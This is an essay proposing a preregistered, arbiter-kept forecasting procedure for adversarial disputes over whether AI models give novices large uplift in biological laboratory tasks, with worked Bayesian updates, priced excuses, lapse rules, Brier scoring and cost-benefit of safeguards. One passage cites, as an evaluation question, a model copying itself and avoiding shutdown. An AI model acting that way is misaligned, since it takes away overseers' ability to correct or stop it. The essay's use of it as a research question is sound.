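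Preregistration commits researchers to a measure but leaves everyone free to decide afterwards what the result means. While running a trial of hospital cardiac units, the physician Archie Cochrane falsely told a group of cardiologists that patients in the units were doing better. They accepted his figures and wanted him to stop the trial as unethical. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* argues that if he had told them the truth, that the units were doing worse, they would have called the experiment flawed and the small difference meaningless. The same post accepts that doubting a surprising result can be sound, since a sonar scan that finds a monster in Loch Ness deserves less trust than one that finds nothing. So people may trust a trial as little as they like, provided they say so before they know the result.

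In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed the idea. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks opponents to describe each other's positions fairly, agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds, and publish the results jointly whatever the outcome. Clark (2022), in slides for the American Society for Nutrition, adds that they must commit to conditions under which their claims would be false.

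Kahneman tried the method in a dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig about why people sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Hertwig thought participants were misreading the word "and". According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Barbara Mellers served as a neutral arbiter, and the three refined the method as they went. They expected that a first experiment might settle nothing. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, combined the two practices by preregistering two studies with 6,181 people. The studies tested three rival hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how much people revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

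Kahneman warned in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds", and the closest precedent for the AI dispute supports him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a spring 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the typical concerned participant's estimate had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the typical skeptic's had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The arguments don't explain all of the movement either, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public.

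The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities, such as a model copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. One difficulty was that the questions most informative to each side were mostly different, so research that resolved one side's doubts often wouldn't have persuaded the other. A claim about what novices can do in a laboratory is much narrower, and a single trial can provide direct evidence about it.

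### Six steps

A procedure for AI biological risk could run as follows, with an arbiter whom both sides accept keeping the record.

1. Tie the claim to a kind of person, a task, a generation of models and a date, and say how large the effect must be.
2. Before each trial, state how likely each result is if the claim is true and if it is false, and the estimate that would follow from each result.
3. List the excuses that either side may offer for an unwelcome result, and give each one a probability.
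4. When the result arrives, publish a new estimate before seeing anyone else's.
5. Let the claim lapse at its date.
6. Score everyone's forecasts over repeated trials.

For the first step, "large novice uplift by 2028" could be restated as the claim that, by the end of 2028, the best publicly available model will raise the share of novices who complete the 2025 trial's three core tasks by at least 15 percentage points over the internet alone. The 15-point threshold is Righetti's example and is about the smallest effect that a trial of that size can reliably detect. This wording prevents proponents from later counting a better written plan as success and skeptics from later asking for a finished weapon.

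The numbers in the second step have to obey conservation of expected evidence. The institute gives the example of an imaginary concerned participant who starts at 25 percent and names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. The participant would drop to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Before the trial starts, the arbiter can send back any numbers that don't average out this way.

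The fourth step avoids a flaw in the survey that followed the 2025 trial. That survey showed forecasters the result and one another's forecasts at the same time. Peer influence may be strong, since both sides in the collaboration on AI risk thought that seeing their peers change their minds would be highly informative.

### The proponent and the skeptic

Suppose researchers run a trial in 2027. Both sides agree that a positive result has a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false.

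The claim runs to the end of 2028, so it could be true even if the 2027 model doesn't yet give large uplift. Suppose that, if the claim is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the 2027 model already does. The trial would detect this 80 percent of the time, and would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time if the model didn't give large uplift. If the claim is true, the chance of a positive result is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.5.

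A positive result is therefore ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.5 divided by 0.05), and a null result is about 0.53 times as likely (0.5 divided by 0.95). Each person multiplies their odds that the claim is true by 10 after a positive result, or by about 0.53 after a null result.

- A proponent at 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1. A positive result raises the odds to 15 to 1, or 0.94, while a null result lowers them to 0.79 to 1, or 0.44.
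- A skeptic at 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9. A positive result raises them to 10 to 9, or 0.53, while a null result lowers the skeptic's estimate to 0.055.

Neither result makes the two agree, but on average they can expect the gap between them to shrink from 50 points to about 39. That is a bigger reduction than the AI-risk group expected from its best question, though it depends on likelihoods chosen for the example. Several trials would shift their views further. If later trials were independent and had the same likelihoods, four null results in a row would bring the proponent down to 0.10, where the skeptic began, and two positive results in a row would bring the skeptic up to 0.92.

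Under these numbers, the proponent must also give the trial a 32 percent chance of a positive result, and the skeptic must give it 9.5 percent. Both therefore expect a null result, but the proponent must still lower their initial estimate by 16 points if the trial produces one.

People tend to lower their probabilities too little at this stage. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' revised opinions with the revisions their own earlier odds required. His book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised them, even the better forecasters, whom he called foxes because they draw on many small ideas and distrust grand ones, moved only about 59 percent of the required distance. A proponent who did the same would stop at about 0.51. If the arbiter has already recorded 0.44, everyone can see the difference.

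### When they disagree about the trial

The two sides may not agree on the likelihoods. A proponent might say the trial is likely to miss real uplift, and a skeptic might say it is likely to find uplift that wouldn't carry over to a real attacker, since the laboratory supplies equipment and materials. The table shows how each view would change the estimates if both sides adopted it.

| View of the trial | Chance of a positive result if the claim is true / false | Proponent, starting at 0.60: after positive / null | Skeptic, starting at 0.10: after positive / null |
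|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.055 |
| It often misses real uplift | 0.2 / 0.05 | 0.86 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.086 |
| It often finds uplift that wouldn't carry over | 0.5 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.074 |

A proponent who thinks the trial often misses real uplift needs to lower their estimate only to 0.56 after a null result. But a positive result then raises their estimate less, and it moves a skeptic who also thinks the trial often misses uplift to only 0.31 instead of 0.53. This proponent must also put the chance of a positive result at only 14 percent, close to the skeptic's 9.5 percent, so the trial can hardly show which of them was right.

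The same trade-off applies to skeptics. A skeptic who says beforehand that a positive result would mean little can stay at a probability of 0.16 after one, but then a null result can't count for much either. A proponent who accepts this view should drop only to 0.52 after a null result. A skeptic who dismisses positive laboratory trials therefore can't also cite the 2025 null result as strong evidence.

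If they still disagree, each can use their own likelihoods, as long as both write them down before the trial. The arbiter can then score both sets of forecasts. The two sides can also look for an easy way to test the likelihoods. For instance, if the proponent thinks novices use models badly, the researchers could add a group with much more training.

### Pricing the excuses

According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, experts in Tetlock's study who had been wrong kept offering the same defences: they were off on timing, it had been a close call, or they had been unlucky. "Wait for the next model" is a defence about timing. All three defences can be true, so a fair rule can't ban them, but it can require people to say in advance how likely each one is.

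In the example, the proponent gave a null result a 0.5 chance even if the claim is true, and that is the total for all the excuses. Most of it, 0.38, is the chance that the 2027 model isn't good enough yet and the trial correctly finds nothing. The other 0.12 is the chance that the model is good enough but the trial misses it. The proponent might divide this 0.12 into 0.06 for novices using the model poorly, 0.04 for the trial being too short and 0.02 for bad luck.

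We can measure how much each excuse matters by asking what the proponent's estimate would be without it. If the researchers trained the novices so well that they couldn't use the model poorly, a null result would lower the estimate to 0.41 instead of 0.44, so that excuse accounts for three percentage points. The excuse that the trial was too short accounts for two. Timing matters far more. If the trial ran at the very end of 2028, nobody could say that the model wasn't ready yet, and a null result would lower the estimate from 0.60 to 0.24.

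The 0.44 already accounts for any excuse on the list, so the proponent can't use one afterwards to return to 0.60. An excuse that wasn't on the list doesn't count until a later trial tests it. Rodriguez and colleagues attributed the 2025 result to bad advice, but that explanation came too late to reduce the update. It can go on the list for the next trial, with a probability that bad advice will again hide the benefit. If newer models make fewer mistakes, that probability should be fairly small.

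### When the claim lapses

If trials of the latest models have found no large uplift by the end of 2028, the proponent has to record the claim as a failure. They can make a new claim about 2032, but they can't carry over the old estimate. Suppose they had originally given large novice uplift a 0.60 chance by 2028 and a 0.80 chance by 2032. That left a 0.20 chance that it would come in the four years after 2028 and a 0.20 chance that it would come later or never. Once 2028 passes without it, only those two equally likely possibilities remain, so the estimate for 2032 should fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

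Skeptics need a lapse rule too. If a trial finds a 15-point gain and a repeat confirms it, a skeptic who denied the claim should record that it came true. If nobody runs a suitable trial before the date, the claim stays unresolved and neither side can count it as a success.

The last step, scoring, rewards people for giving honest probabilities. One simple method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. After one null result, the proponent's 32 percent forecast scores 0.10 and the skeptic's 9.5 percent scores 0.01. After one positive result, the scores are 0.46 and 0.82. If each repeated the same forecast for five trials and one came out positive, their totals would be almost equal.

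Five trials is about as many as anyone could run before 2029, even at Righetti's proposed rate of two a year, so the arbiter should score more than one question per trial. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters in their survey on 12 questions with known answers. Even with 12 questions, the differences between groups were not statistically reliable, and Parry and colleagues say their cut-off for the most accurate fifth was arbitrary.

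Everyone should also answer the same questions at the same time. According to Mellers in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Hauenstein and colleagues criticized earlier forecasting tournaments for letting people choose which questions to answer and when. Some forecasters may have looked more accurate than they were because they picked easy questions. In the dispute about AI, a skeptic could build a good record by forecasting only small trials, which rarely find anything, and a proponent could do so by forecasting only benchmark scores.

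### Belief and precaution

Proponents sometimes reply that the exact estimate doesn't matter because the danger is so large that society should take precautions anyway. They may be right about the precautions. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert, exceeds the cost of taking it.

The typical expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected certain AI capabilities to raise the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the extra 1.2 points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $10 billion at the value per death that Righetti used. If large novice uplift would bring that much extra risk, and safeguards costing $500 million a year would prevent half of it, the safeguards would be worth their cost when the probability of large uplift is above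 about 0.10 ($500 million divided by half of $10 billion).

The proponent should support these safeguards at 0.60 and still support them at 0.44 after a null result. A stricter policy, such as a ban on releasing models above some level of capability, might prevent the same loss but cost $2.5 billion a year. It would be worth its cost only at a probability above 0.50, so the proponent should support it before the null result and oppose it afterwards. The skeptic starts exactly at the break-even point for the cheaper safeguards, so the skeptic should oppose them after the null result.

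The cost assumptions are invented, and the loss could be much larger, since 100,000 deaths is only the minimum for such an epidemic. A larger loss would lower the break-even probabilities, so fewer decisions would depend on a trial. One skeptic in the collaboration on AI risk thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock made a similar point about money in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). If a mistake would cost trillions, spending millions to make it only slightly less likely can pay for itself. That is also a good argument for funding the trials, since the one in 2025 cost $1.9 million.

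Still, the proponent should lower the estimate. If the right policy is the same at 0.60 and at 0.44, the proponent loses nothing by moving to 0.44. Other people may be using the estimate to decide about a policy with a higher break-even point. And someone who never lowers the estimate can't tell when safeguards stop being worth their cost, which in this example would happen after about four null results.

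Preparing safeguards can be worthwhile at a probability of danger too low to justify switching them on, because preparation is relatively inexpensive, while active safeguards would block many legitimate biologists. In his piece for METR, Righetti argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. He also wants companies to think in advance about which results would lead them to switch the safeguards on.

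### Objections to the procedure

Forecasts of rare events are noisy, and a few years without an epidemic can't show whose forecasts were better. The procedure avoids this by scoring forecasts of trials, but estimating the risk of an epidemic from novices' laboratory success still takes judgement. After the 2025 trial, forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk much less than their predictions of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish. Each side should therefore write down how it converts novices' success into epidemic risk, even though nobody can check the conversion.

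Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small planning exercise that compared novices using an early version of its Beam model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection cautioned that the results were not statistically significant, and one person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection had only begun laboratory trials, which it intends for more capable models.

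Tying the claim to "the best publicly available model" at a given date helps because a trial of last year's model then counts as partial evidence, with the likelihoods adjusted for the model's age. Righetti notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once researchers have recruited the participants. He suggests that a trial could run continuously, adding participants as new models come out. His proposal for regular trials assumes, however, that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the decision to publish has to rest mostly on forecasts made beforehand.

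The hardest objection is that some proponents say they have evidence they can't safely publish. The procedure only governs how far someone moves from a starting estimate such as 0.60, whatever their reasons for it, so secret evidence that a proponent had before the trial is no reason to ignore the result. But new secret evidence could properly raise an estimate in the same month that a null result lowers it. The proponent could give the new evidence to a small panel, which would decide before the trial ends how much it should change the odds, and publish only that number.

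The 2025 trial had a somewhat similar panel, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts that weighed the risks of publishing the results and then authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. A panel that judged secret evidence for both sides would also need members chosen by the skeptics, who would otherwise have no reason to accept its number.
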